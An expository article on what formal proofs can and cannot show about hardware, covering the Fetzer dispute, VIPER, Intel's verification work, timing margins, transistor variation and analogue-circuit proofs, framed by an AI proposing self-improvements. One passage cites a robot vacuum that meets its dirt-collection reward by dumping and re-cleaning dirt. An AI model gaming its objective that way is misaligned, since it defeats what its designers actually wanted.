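# Limits of formal verification for hardware improvements and for random or learned parts of AI systems

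## What a formal proof about a machine shows and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to show that a model of a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case the model allows. Engineers use it on processor arithmetic, operating-system kernels, compilers and the protocols that keep a computer's memory consistent. A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. The first version of Intel's Pentium processor could, in very rare circumstances, divide two numbers wrongly, and the error cost the company $475 million. Intel then developed tools that prove its arithmetic circuits correct for all possible data, as Hager, Bryant and colleagues (2017) describe in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science*.

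Formal verification proves a theorem about a description of a machine. A chip is a physical object, and only measurement can show how well it matches its description. Related difficulties arise with random components and with components whose behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed. Some AI researchers have hoped that an AI system might alter itself only when a proof accompanies the change, and these difficulties bear on that hope.

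Suppose an AI system proposes two changes to the computer it runs on: an adder circuit that needs fewer logic gates, and a recipe for transistors that switch faster. An engineer can prove that the new adder computes the same sums as the old one. Nobody can prove in that sense that the new transistors are faster, or that they will still be faster after five years in a hot cabinet. Those claims rest on measurements of devices already made and on the expectation that later devices will behave like them.

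### Specification, machine model and proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it doesn't. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ. The specification is the property written precisely enough for a proof to refer to it. If the system includes hardware, the proof also needs a machine model. This is a mathematical description of the hardware that the proof assumes is accurate.

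In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) describe a formal proof as showing that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The proof does not show that the assumptions hold. Wing (2020) makes the same point in *Trustworthy AI*, writing that whoever verifies a system has to assume that the descriptions of the environment and of the property being verified are correct.

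A one-bit adder is a small example of the procedure. It takes two bits, a and b, and a carry c from the column to its right, and produces a sum bit s and a carry k for the column to its left. The specification Φ is a + b + c = 2k + s in ordinary arithmetic. Both designs compute s as a XOR b XOR c, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The old design computes k as (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c). The new one computes it as (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)), which reuses the a XOR b gate from the sum and reduces the adder from seven two-input gates to five.

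| a | b | c | a + b + c | s | k, old design | k, new design | 2k + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Three bits have only eight combinations, so the table is a complete proof. The fourth and last columns agree in every row, so both designs meet the specification. The two carry columns also agree. Showing this is equivalence checking, which means proving that two circuit descriptions compute the same logical function.

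A 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁵ input combinations, and a computer checking a billion of them each second would need nearly 1,200 years. The proof instead uses the circuit's structure to cover every combination at once. The table gives, for each column i, the identity aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = 2cᵢ₊₁ + sᵢ. Multiplying this by 2ⁱ and summing over the 32 columns puts every intermediate carry on both sides with the same weight, so these carries cancel. This leaves A + B + c₀ = 2³²c₃₂ + S, where A, B and S are the numbers represented by the bits aᵢ, bᵢ and sᵢ.

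These proofs treat the voltage on a wire as an exact zero or one that settles before the next clock tick. Engineers call this idealisation the digital abstraction. In the scheme of Seshia and colleagues, it is one of the proof's assumptions. A faster transistor changes how soon the voltage settles, which the abstraction leaves out.

### Undecidability, cost and evidence

People who say that proof "has limits" may mean any of three quite different things.

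One limit is undecidability. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of its input-output behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem follows from the fact that no program can decide whether every program halts. pron's *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the standard argument for this. Suppose a program H could tell whether any program halts on any input. Then someone could write a program G that takes a program y, uses H to check whether y halts when run on its own text, and loops forever if it does or stops if it does not. Run on its own text, G would halt exactly when it does not halt, so H cannot exist. The same result rules out a procedure that can tell whether any program adds correctly. For any program M and input x, someone could write a new program that first runs M on x,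 discards the result, and then adds its own inputs correctly. The new program is a correct adder exactly when M halts on x, so a procedure that recognised every correct adder would also decide halting.

The amount of computation required is another limit. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its states, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out. But 300 bits of memory already have about 10⁹⁰ states, too many to check one by one.

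Good design can largely overcome both obstacles. An engineer needs only one program that does the job and is written so that it can feasibly be proved correct, not a method that works for every program. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 essay by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point about processors in 2005. Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that people can choose the intermediate lemmas and a machine can then check the proof. He added that, if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

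Designing a machine to be easy to verify does much less to supply the evidence that a proof about it depends on. Some premises of such a proof are empirical, such as that a gate settles within a certain number of picoseconds or that one batch of chips resembles the last. A simpler circuit is easier to reason about and may have fewer parts that can break, but its simplicity is not evidence that the factory built it as designed. Uncertainty also accumulates across empirical premises, as it does not across valid deductive steps. If an argument needs a hundred independent premises and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%. The need for evidence is the only one of the three limits that applies to the faster transistor. A proof that the transistor is faster needs premises that come from measurement, but no theorem about programs rules out such a proof, and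 no shortage of computing time prevents it.

### The dispute over Fetzer's argument

Computer scientists argued over this point, with some bitterness, in the late 1980s. James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, started the dispute in 1988 with *Program verification*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, which can be studied by deduction, but that a program is a causal model of that structure. Once a program is in a machine, it makes things happen, and he held that people can learn what those things will be only by experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

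Fetzer's main target was C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had written in 1969 that "purely deductive reasoning" from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Hoare wrote of executing the program "in any given environment", but one published account of the dispute left out that phrase, as the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a 1990 letter. The phrase matters, but it doesn't settle the question, because Hoare was right if "environment" means a mathematical description, while Fetzer's objection stands if it means the physical surroundings of a real computer.

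In *Editorial Process Verification* (March 1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field had ever promised absolute guarantees about programs running on hardware. Fetzer answered that the compilers, operating systems and hardware they claimed to verify are physical things, so absolute verification does not apply to them. He said relative verification does apply but is never conclusive.

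The charge that Fetzer had invented his opponents was only partly fair. John McCarthy, a pioneer of both AI and program proofs, drafted a reply in September 1989. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) gave the field's goal as "to eliminate testing the program on cases", which is close to the ambition Fetzer attacked. But it also lists five ways a verified program can still go wrong: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler may be incorrect, the program that checks the proof may be faulty, and the specification may differ from what the customer wanted.

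The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), traced much of the quarrel to a failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. A proof makes a theorem certain only for the model. How far the theorem applies to the machine depends on how well the model fits it, and the evidence for that fit is usually empirical. All applied mathematics is in this position, and Barwise thought computers better placed than most of its subjects, since people build them and understand how they work. Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had gone further, writing that the gap between a physical AND gate and its Boolean function is so small that to make much of it is to deny that physical science is possible. That is persuasive for familiar kinds of gate because people have long experience with them, but a newly proposed transistor has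 no such record.

Peter Ladkin gave a quicker refutation in a 2019 mailing-list post, *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a logical truth, every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a specification that rules nothing out. Verifying a program against any specification that constrains what a physical machine will do still requires the empirical premise.

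Fetzer eventually took a moderate position. In a Usenet post of February 1990, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, he held that proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been trading insults with him, replied that he agreed with effectively all of it. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) judges Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who claims that verification lets engineers abandon testing. That seems right, and it fits the practice Paulson describes. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full functional proof, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, the system's speed, and whether the interface is the one they intended.

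### VIPER and the word "verified"

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. To make it easier to verify, the designers gave it few instructions and no interrupts of the usual kind, and made it stop when it detected an error. Promotional material presented VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market to have both a mathematically precise specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who had done the proofs, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that she had proved much less than that.

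The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail:

- The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers.
- The major-state model breaks each instruction into a sequence of events.
- The block model shows units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, with the lines between them.
- The gate-level design is the circuit itself.

Cohn proved that the major-state model agrees with the top level. But both use the same unevaluated expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what that unit computes. For the block model, she derived the effect of every instruction in several million elementary inferences, but for practical reasons she did not finish comparing it with the top level. She knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level, where the designers had relied on a systematic form of simulation.

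Brock and Hunt (1991) reached the same verdict in a review for NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*. They found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct against the top level. They also noted that the specification defines addition as an operation on strings of 32 bits, but that the formal work contains no proof that this operation adds signed or unsigned numbers. The proof of the adder above needed this link between bits and numbers when it let rows of bits stand for the numbers A, B and S. Without it, a programmer could not have proved that a VIPER program adds two integers.

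Even a finished chain of proofs would have left gaps at the top, in the specification, and at the bottom, between the model and the physical chip. The specification omits what happens when an operator resets the machine or when the memory fails to respond, so Cohn had to assume that neither occurs. She found minor errors in the top-level specification and in the major-state model that were not present in the chips, which were already in production and which the manufacturers had apparently built from other documents. She also swapped the names of two lines when translating the block diagram into logic, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and found the mistake only later, by unsystematic inspection. Proof could not extend to the chip itself because, as Cohn wrote, "a material device can only be observed and measured".

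John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, agreed. He wrote in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that physical devices wear out and break down regardless of their logic, and that his team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdown as into making the design correct. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) thought the affair reflected a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

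Cohn, who disclaimed expertise in reliability, guessed that the correctness of an abstract design contributed rather little to the reliability of real systems. That guess is now dated, because verification has become a routine part of computer-aided chip design and the formal link between specification and design is far stronger than it was for VIPER. The links from the specification to the designer's intention and from the design to the physical chip remain informal or empirical, because better theorem provers cannot turn them into theorems.

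### Wrong specifications and faulty proofs

In an essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser applies the same caution to the phrases "provably secure" and "provably safe", with cryptography as his main example. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption scheme only by factoring a large number. The proof assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. It also left out attackers who can trick a user into decrypting a chosen message, and Ronald Rivest soon observed that they have a much easier task. Other attacks use the power that a computer draws while it encrypts, which the specification usually omits.

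Proofs can be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break and that the proof contained a previously unnoticed error. Muehlhauser concludes that nobody can be completely certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof is free of mistakes.

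Errors in proofs are easier to reduce than errors in specifications. Machine checking makes proof errors much rarer. The checker could itself be faulty, but McCarthy argued that people can take great care over it because it is a single program. Paulson reports that the bugs found in CompCert, a verified C compiler, were in its unverified parts. No comparable remedy exists for specifications. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, which can meet its specification by endlessly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. No one can prove that such a requirement is the right one, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to compare it with.

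### What a clean test record supports

Where a premise is empirical, the simplest evidence for it is a run of trials without a failure. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which so clean a record would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the zero-failure bound. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 such trials, the approximate bound is 0.003 and the exact one is 0.00299. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, n trials would all succeed at most about 5% of the time. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n.

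Under this bound, an engineer needs three billion trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a billion. To rule out, at the same confidence, a fault that affects only one of the adder's 2⁶⁵ input combinations, she would need about three times as many random trials as it would take to test every combination once. Random testing also suits software and digital logic poorly, because their behaviour can change abruptly from one input to the next. Paulson compares them to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

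The bound also holds only for the conditions of the trials. If an engineer picks 3,000 transistors at random from one batch, tests them at 25 °C and sees no failures, she may claim a failure rate below one in a thousand for that batch, at that temperature, over the length of the test. To claim the same for next year's batch at 90 °C, she needs a further argument, from physics or from more tests.

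## Why a faster transistor is established by measurement

Engineers describe a chip at several levels of detail, as the designers of VIPER did, and can prove that most of these descriptions agree. The one link that no proof covers is between the lowest-level description, of transistors and wires, and the silicon, and a circuit's speed depends on that link.

### From the instruction set to silicon

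A processor's instruction set lists the commands a program can use and what each one does. One level down, a register-transfer description gives the value that every register will hold after the next clock tick. A register is a small store that keeps its bits from one tick to the next. Design software turns this description into a network of logic gates, builds each gate from a few transistors, and lays out the transistors and wires as shapes for the factory to print.

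| Level | What engineers can prove | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | A program meets its specification | The processor carries out every instruction as the manual describes |
| Register-transfer description | Each operation gives the result that the instruction set requires | The specification is right, and the rest of the chip sends only permitted inputs |
| Logic gates | The gates compute the same function as the register-transfer description | Every voltage settles to a zero or a one before the next tick |
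| Transistors and wires | Every signal arrives in time, if the listed delays are correct | The listed delays are correct |
| Silicon | Nothing; engineers measure samples | Other chips behave like the samples |

Proofs about logic gates rely on the digital abstraction, which circuit designers work hard to make nearly true. In a chip that runs at 0.7 V, gates might output less than 0.1 V for a zero and more than 0.6 V for a one, but accept any input below 0.25 V as a zero and any above 0.45 V as a one. The 0.15 V difference between the output and input limits is a margin, the slack between what a device is expected to do and what the design requires of it. Noise smaller than the margin does no harm. Each gate also restores the voltage to a clean level, so small errors do not build up along a chain of gates.

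Every wire that changes value still has to cross the band between 0.25 V and 0.45 V, where its voltage counts as neither zero nor one. The abstraction works only if no register reads the wire during the crossing. Designers can ensure this within a circuit that runs on one clock, but they can't guarantee it for outside signals that aren't synchronized to that clock. For those signals, they add registers that give the voltage more time to settle, which makes errors very rare but not impossible.

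### What chip makers prove

Equivalence checking is a routine part of chip design. For the one-bit adder, comparing two columns of a table was enough. For a larger circuit, the checking software connects both designs to the same inputs and feeds each pair of corresponding outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 only when the two outputs differ. It looks for an input that makes one of these XOR gates give 1. If it proves that no such input exists, the designs are equivalent. When the registers in the two designs correspond, the software can treat the logic between one set of registers and the next as a separate, smaller problem.

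Intel uses such tools to link its register-transfer descriptions to transistor schematics (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, 2009). Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) date the company's focus on verifying arithmetic circuits to the Pentium division bug of 1994. By 2021, comprehensive formal verification of execution engines had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021).

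The Core i7 project was unusual because proof largely replaced testing for a major part of the chip, the execution cluster. This cluster carries out the computation for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small internal steps into which a processor breaks its instructions. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test. The proofs took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working on them at any one time. The team used ordinary simulation for early checks and some stress tests, but dropped the large campaign of random tests that would normally follow.

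Their main method was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and computes the output. A symbolic simulator puts variables on the wires, so an AND gate with inputs a and b gives the formula "a AND b", and one run covers every value of a and b. To keep the formulas manageable, the engineer can replace a signal with "unknown". If the property still holds, it holds for either value of the signal. Most microinstructions needed only one direct run, but the engineers had to split multiplication and division into stages.

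For each microinstruction, the theorem had the form "if these constraints hold, the result equals the specified function of the inputs". To prove the constraints on the cluster's own state, the team wrote an invariant, a statement that holds at start-up and that every clock tick preserves. It had roughly 800 parts, largely because the chip saves power by switching off the clocks of idle circuits. The team turned the constraints on signals from the rest of the chip into automatic checks and ran them during simulations of the whole processor, which exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict. So even here, some of the evidence for the proofs' premises came from simulation.

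Three bugs in the cluster still reached silicon, and simulation of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues trace three of the five to incorrect specifications, two to proofs that the team had not finished in time, and none to faulty reasoning. In one case the cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory system, but the protocol led to the wrong kind of fault report. They report that fewer bugs reached silicon from this cluster than from any other on the chip, which is encouraging, though the clusters do different jobs and the comparison was not controlled.

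Even a correct specification may leave out something that later turns out to matter. For example, a proof that an instruction returns the right number does not show that secret data stays hidden. After the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, vulnerabilities that let attackers extract secret data from processors, Bar Kama and Kaivola used symbolic simulation to look for leaks in the execution cluster. They found potential leaks that nobody had known about, even though Intel had been verifying that part of the processor for years.

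Simulation remains the main way to check a whole processor, although it covers very little of what the chip will do. A simulation of the entire Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the processor itself ran at 2.66 billion at launch. At that rate, one simulation would need about 34 years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. Kaivola and colleagues estimate that all the simulation Intel ran on its large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor. Testing then continued on the first chips for nine to twelve months. One reason they give is that "the actual behaviour of the circuit may diverge from the logical description".

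Formal methods are common in chip design but far from universal. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* reports that about half of chip projects with more than ten million gates use property checking, in which software tries to prove stated properties of a design. Simulation is about twice as widely used. *Part 9*, from the chip-design software maker Siemens EDA, reports that the use of property checking had grown by 4.2% a year since 2012, based on the 2022 edition of the company's industry survey with Wilson Research Group. These figures overstate how much of the industry's hardware is verified by proof, because a project counts as a user even if it proves properties of only a small part of its chip.

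The latest edition of that survey, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on fixed-function or custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which customers configure after manufacture. The Siemens Verification Academy reports that functional verification, by proof or simulation, took an average of 49% of project time in the first group. Only 5% of that group reported first-silicon success, where the first version back from the factory is fit for production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

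The cause of this fall is unclear. Participants blamed logic errors for many of the repeat manufacturing rounds, but they also blamed firmware, power, clocking and timing. Harry Foster, Siemens's chief scientist for verification, warns in his post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that the data do not establish any single cause. The survey also drew heavily on people who design processors and AI accelerators, and a 2024 change in how participants were recruited makes it difficult to compare the results with earlier editions.

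An earlier edition reported that logic and clocking flaws had become less common than in 2012, yet first-silicon success had fallen. Siemens EDA attributed the fall to other problems, including signal paths that were too fast or too slow, drops in supply voltage, and faults where analogue and digital circuits meet. Proofs that rely on the digital abstraction cannot find these kinds of problems.

### Setup and hold times

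Signals travel from one register to the next through a path of logic gates. After a clock tick, the sending register takes a time t_reg to put out its new value, and the gates take a further t_logic. The value then has to be steady for a setup time, t_setup, before the next tick, or the receiving register may not capture it. If T is the time between ticks, the slowest path must satisfy

t_reg + t_logic + t_setup ≤ T

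The receiving register also needs its old input to stay steady for a short hold time, t_hold, after a tick. The new value must not arrive during that time, so the fastest path must satisfy

t_reg + t_logic > t_hold

In a real chip, the tick reaches some registers slightly earlier than others. Designers allow for this difference, called skew, by adding it to the left side of the setup condition and the right side of the hold condition.

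Suppose that every gate in both designs of the 32-bit adder takes 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), t_reg is 30 ps, t_setup is 20 ps and the skew is at most 15 ps. In the new design, the slowest signal passes through three gates in the first column and two in each of the other 31, or 65 gates in all. It needs 30 + 650 + 20 + 15 = 715 ps, which fits a clock period of 750 ps. In the old design, a carry can pass through three gates in every column, or 96 gates, so it needs 1,025 ps, which is too long for that period. The proof that the two adders compute the same function does not show that only the new one works at this clock speed.

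Now suppose that new transistors cut gate and register delays, setup times and hold times by 30%. The new adder then needs only 505 ps. But elsewhere on the chip, one register may feed another directly, with no gates between them. With the old transistors, the new value arrived after 30 ps, and the receiving register needed the old value for 27 ps (a 12 ps hold time plus 15 ps of skew), which left 3 ps to spare. With the new transistors, the new value arrives after 21 ps. The hold time falls to 8.4 ps, but if the skew comes from the wires, it is still 15 ps. The register therefore needs the old value for 23.4 ps, and the new value arrives 2.4 ps too early.

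The faster transistors have broken a working circuit, because the receiving register may now capture a value one clock cycle too early. Slowing the clock will not fix this, because the hold condition does not depend on the clock period T. The designer has to add delay to the path.

The logical proof of the adder still holds when the transistor changes. It shows that the outputs represent A + B + c₀ if every wire settles before a register reads it and stays steady until the register has finished reading. The engineer has to establish again that the new chip meets this condition, whether a person or an AI system proposed the new transistor.

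Part of that work is also deduction. Timing software adds up the delays along every path and checks both conditions without trying any inputs. If the delays are right and the software is sound, this proves that every signal arrives in time. But the engineer has to supply the delays, and she cannot reuse the old ones for a new transistor.

### Where the delays come from

A factory that develops a new transistor makes test wafers carrying transistors of many widths and lengths. Instruments apply voltages to them and record the currents. Engineers then fit a compact model, a set of equations for the transistor's electrical behaviour whose parameters they choose to match the measurements. A very simple model gives the current as

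I = k(V − Vₜ)^α

Here V is the supply voltage and Vₜ is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor begins to conduct strongly. The constants k and α come from fitting, and the models designers use have many more parameters. To switch the next gate, a transistor has to move a charge of about CV, where C is the capacitance of that gate and the wire leading to it, so the delay is about CV/I. A circuit simulator uses the full model to calculate delays for each type of gate at various voltages, temperatures and loads, and the timing software reads the delays from the resulting tables.

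Suppose V is 0.7 V and Vₜ is 0.3 V, but one transistor's threshold is 0.03 V higher. Its delay grows by a factor of (0.40/0.37)^α, which is an increase of 8% if α is 1 and 17% if α is 2. If the chip runs at 0.5 V to save power, the same shift increases the delay by between 18% and 38%. The circuit's logic does not determine α, and an engineer who fitted it at one voltage also needs evidence that it still applies at another.

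Physical theory cannot supply the missing premise without measurement, even though quantum mechanics and electrostatics govern how a transistor behaves. Engineers use simulations based on these theories to decide which devices are worth building. But to calculate how a manufactured device will behave, they need its actual dimensions and composition, which have to be measured. Practical simulations also contain approximations that engineers calibrate against real devices. Theory can greatly reduce the number of measurements engineers need, and it gives them reason to trust the results a little beyond the tested range.

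One common way to compare two transistors is to build a ring oscillator from each. This is a loop of n inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, where n is odd. The loop has no stable state, because a signal comes back inverted after each trip. It therefore switches back and forth for as long as it has power. A full cycle takes two trips around the loop, so if each inverter has delay t, the frequency is

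f = 1/(2nt)

A ring of 101 inverters runs at about 495 MHz if each takes 10 ps, and at about 707 MHz if each takes 7 ps. Measuring this increase gives direct evidence that the new transistor cuts delay by 30%. The measurement does not cover other operating conditions or ageing, and it gives only the average delay. If the delays of individual inverters vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 ps, the average over 101 of them has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 ps. A chip can fail because of a few unusually slow transistors, so engineers also need to know how much the individual delays vary.

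### Variation between transistors

Two transistors of identical design, side by side on one chip, have slightly different threshold voltages. Pelgrom's law, named after the engineer Marcel Pelgrom, gives the size of the difference:

σ(ΔVₜ) = A/√(WL)

ΔVₜ is the difference between the two thresholds and σ is its standard deviation. W and L are the width and length of the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor, and A is a constant that engineers measure for each manufacturing process.

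Small transistors vary more because they average over fewer atoms. The threshold voltage depends partly on impurity atoms beneath the gate, which land there at random. If a large transistor has 10,000 of them on average, the number typically varies by about √10,000 = 100, or 1%, while for a small one with an average of 100, it varies by about 10, or 10%. The number of atoms is proportional to the gate area WL, so its relative variation is proportional to 1/√(WL). In many recent transistors, other irregularities such as the grain of the metal gate matter more, but a smaller device also averages over fewer of those.

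If A is 2 mV·µm, for example, σ(ΔVₜ) is 2 mV for transistors one micrometre square and about 32 mV for transistors 0.1 micrometres wide and 0.04 long. A shift of roughly 32 mV slowed the gate in the earlier example by 8% to 17%. Halving both the width and the length doubles the variation. A new transistor may therefore be faster on average and still need a larger margin for its slowest examples.

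A chip needs all its paths to work, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose that a chip has 10,000 critical paths, the ones with least time to spare. Suppose also that their delays vary independently and follow a normal distribution, and that each has a margin of four standard deviations, or 4 sigma. The chance that one path is too slow is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The share of good chips is then

(1 − 3.17 × 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 0.73

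About 27% of the chips fail. With a 5-sigma margin, the chance that one path fails falls to about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and about 0.3% of the chips fail.

The arithmetic is accurate enough, but the calculated share of good chips is very sensitive to the measured value of sigma. An estimate of sigma from 51 normally distributed measurements has a standard error of about 10%. If the true sigma is 10% larger than the estimate, a supposed 4-sigma margin is really 3.64 sigma, and the share of good chips falls from 73% to 25%. With a supposed 5-sigma margin, the share falls only from 99.7% to about 97%.

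The assumption of a normal distribution also needs evidence, because 51 measurements give almost no information about events that happen three times in ten million. By the zero-failure bound, an engineer confirming the 5-sigma failure rate directly would need to test about 10.5 million independent paths without a failure, which is all the critical paths on about a thousand chips.

Delays on a real chip are correlated. For example, if one wafer gets slightly thicker layers than another, all its transistors may be slower. For a fixed margin in sigmas, this correlation increases the share of good chips, because the slow paths tend to fall on the same chips. In the 4-sigma example, if half the variance of each path's delay is common to the whole chip, about 96% of the chips are good. If all of it is common, a chip's paths pass or fail together, and about 99.997% of the chips are good.

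But correlation also makes each sigma larger, which can matter more. For example, each path on a chip might have 25 gates, and each gate's delay might have a standard deviation of 1 ps. If the gates vary independently, fast ones partly offset slow ones, and the path's standard deviation is √25 = 5 ps. If they all vary together, it is 25 ps. An engineer who assumes independence and allows a margin of 25 ps thinks she has 5 sigma and expects 99.7% of chips to be good. If all the gates on each chip actually vary together, she has 1 sigma, and only about 84% are good. She has to compare transistors within chips, between chips and between wafers to find out how their variation is correlated.

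### Proofs about analogue circuits

Formal verification can also start below the digital abstraction, with continuous voltages and currents. If this worked for every gate on a chip, engineers could prove, rather than assume, that each voltage settles in time for a given set of circuit equations and range of transistor parameters. Sensors, radios and power supplies also contain circuits that are analogue by design, and their faults are costly. Foster reported from the 2022 survey that analogue flaws forced repeat manufacturing rounds even in many designs with more than a million gates.

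The best argument for such proofs is that they cover continuous ranges, while a simulation follows one circuit with one set of parameter values. An engineer with 20 uncertain parameters would need about a million simulations to try every combination of their highest and lowest values, and the worst case might lie in between. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* explains that a formal tool, unlike simulation, can cover whole sets of starting states and continuous ranges of parameters at once.

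That work uses an oscillator built around a tunnel diode as its example. Two quantities describe the state of the circuit at any moment, the voltage V_d across the diode and the current I_L through a coil. They change according to

C dV_d/dt = I_L − I_d(V_d)

L dI_L/dt = V_in − V_d − R·I_L

where C, L and R are the capacitance, inductance and resistance, V_in is the supply voltage, and I_d(V_d) is the diode's current at each voltage. The analysis starts with every voltage from 0.42 V to 0.52 V, at a current of 0.6 milliamperes. It then computes an enclosure, a set proved to contain every state that the circuit can reach from there under the model. The computed set is an invariant: once the circuit's state is inside, it stays inside. An engineer can use such a set to prove properties of the oscillation for all these starting states. The proof still takes the curve I_d and the values of the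 components as given, and for a real oscillator those come from measurement.

Size is the main obstacle. The computer has to enclose complicated sets of states in shapes it can handle, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose the true set of states is a square that turns by 45 degrees per step. At each step, the computer turns its previous enclosure by the same angle and encloses the result in a new upright square, whose sides are √2 times as long. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the enclosure's sides are 16 times as long as the true square's. An oscillator's states also move in a loop, and *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* reports that this kind of excess can make the method fail on more complex circuits.

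Specialists acknowledge these limits. Tarraf and Hedrich, in *Automatic Abstraction of Analog Circuits to Hybrid Automata*, called the verification of analogue circuits at transistor level "still an open problem". They used a simpler model that switches between a few modes, each with its own equations. Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich, in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using State Space-Based Model Order Reduction*, judged direct verification infeasible because the circuits are too complex and nonlinear, and they also simplified the model first.

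Recent work has verified much larger circuits by exploiting their regular structure. Some engineers build neural networks from analogue circuits, which can use less energy and area than digital ones but deviate from their intended values as manufacturing varies. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) derives a polynomial model of one neuron from a transistor-level analysis under varying process parameters. It then uses this model throughout the network and computes a set containing all possible outputs of each layer in turn. On three classification tasks, including one with a convolutional network of the kind used for images, the computation took a few seconds on a home computer. Random simulation took up to a day for a network that recognises handwritten digits.

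Polynomial zonotopes, the shapes used for the enclosures, record variation that several quantities share. Suppose that one manufacturing parameter u, between −1 and 1, affects two voltages, x = 1 + 0.1u and y = 2 + 0.1u. Using only the ranges of x and y, we can calculate that y − x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, but using the formulas, we find that it is exactly 1. A polynomial zonotope stores such formulas and also allows terms such as u², so it can represent curved relationships.

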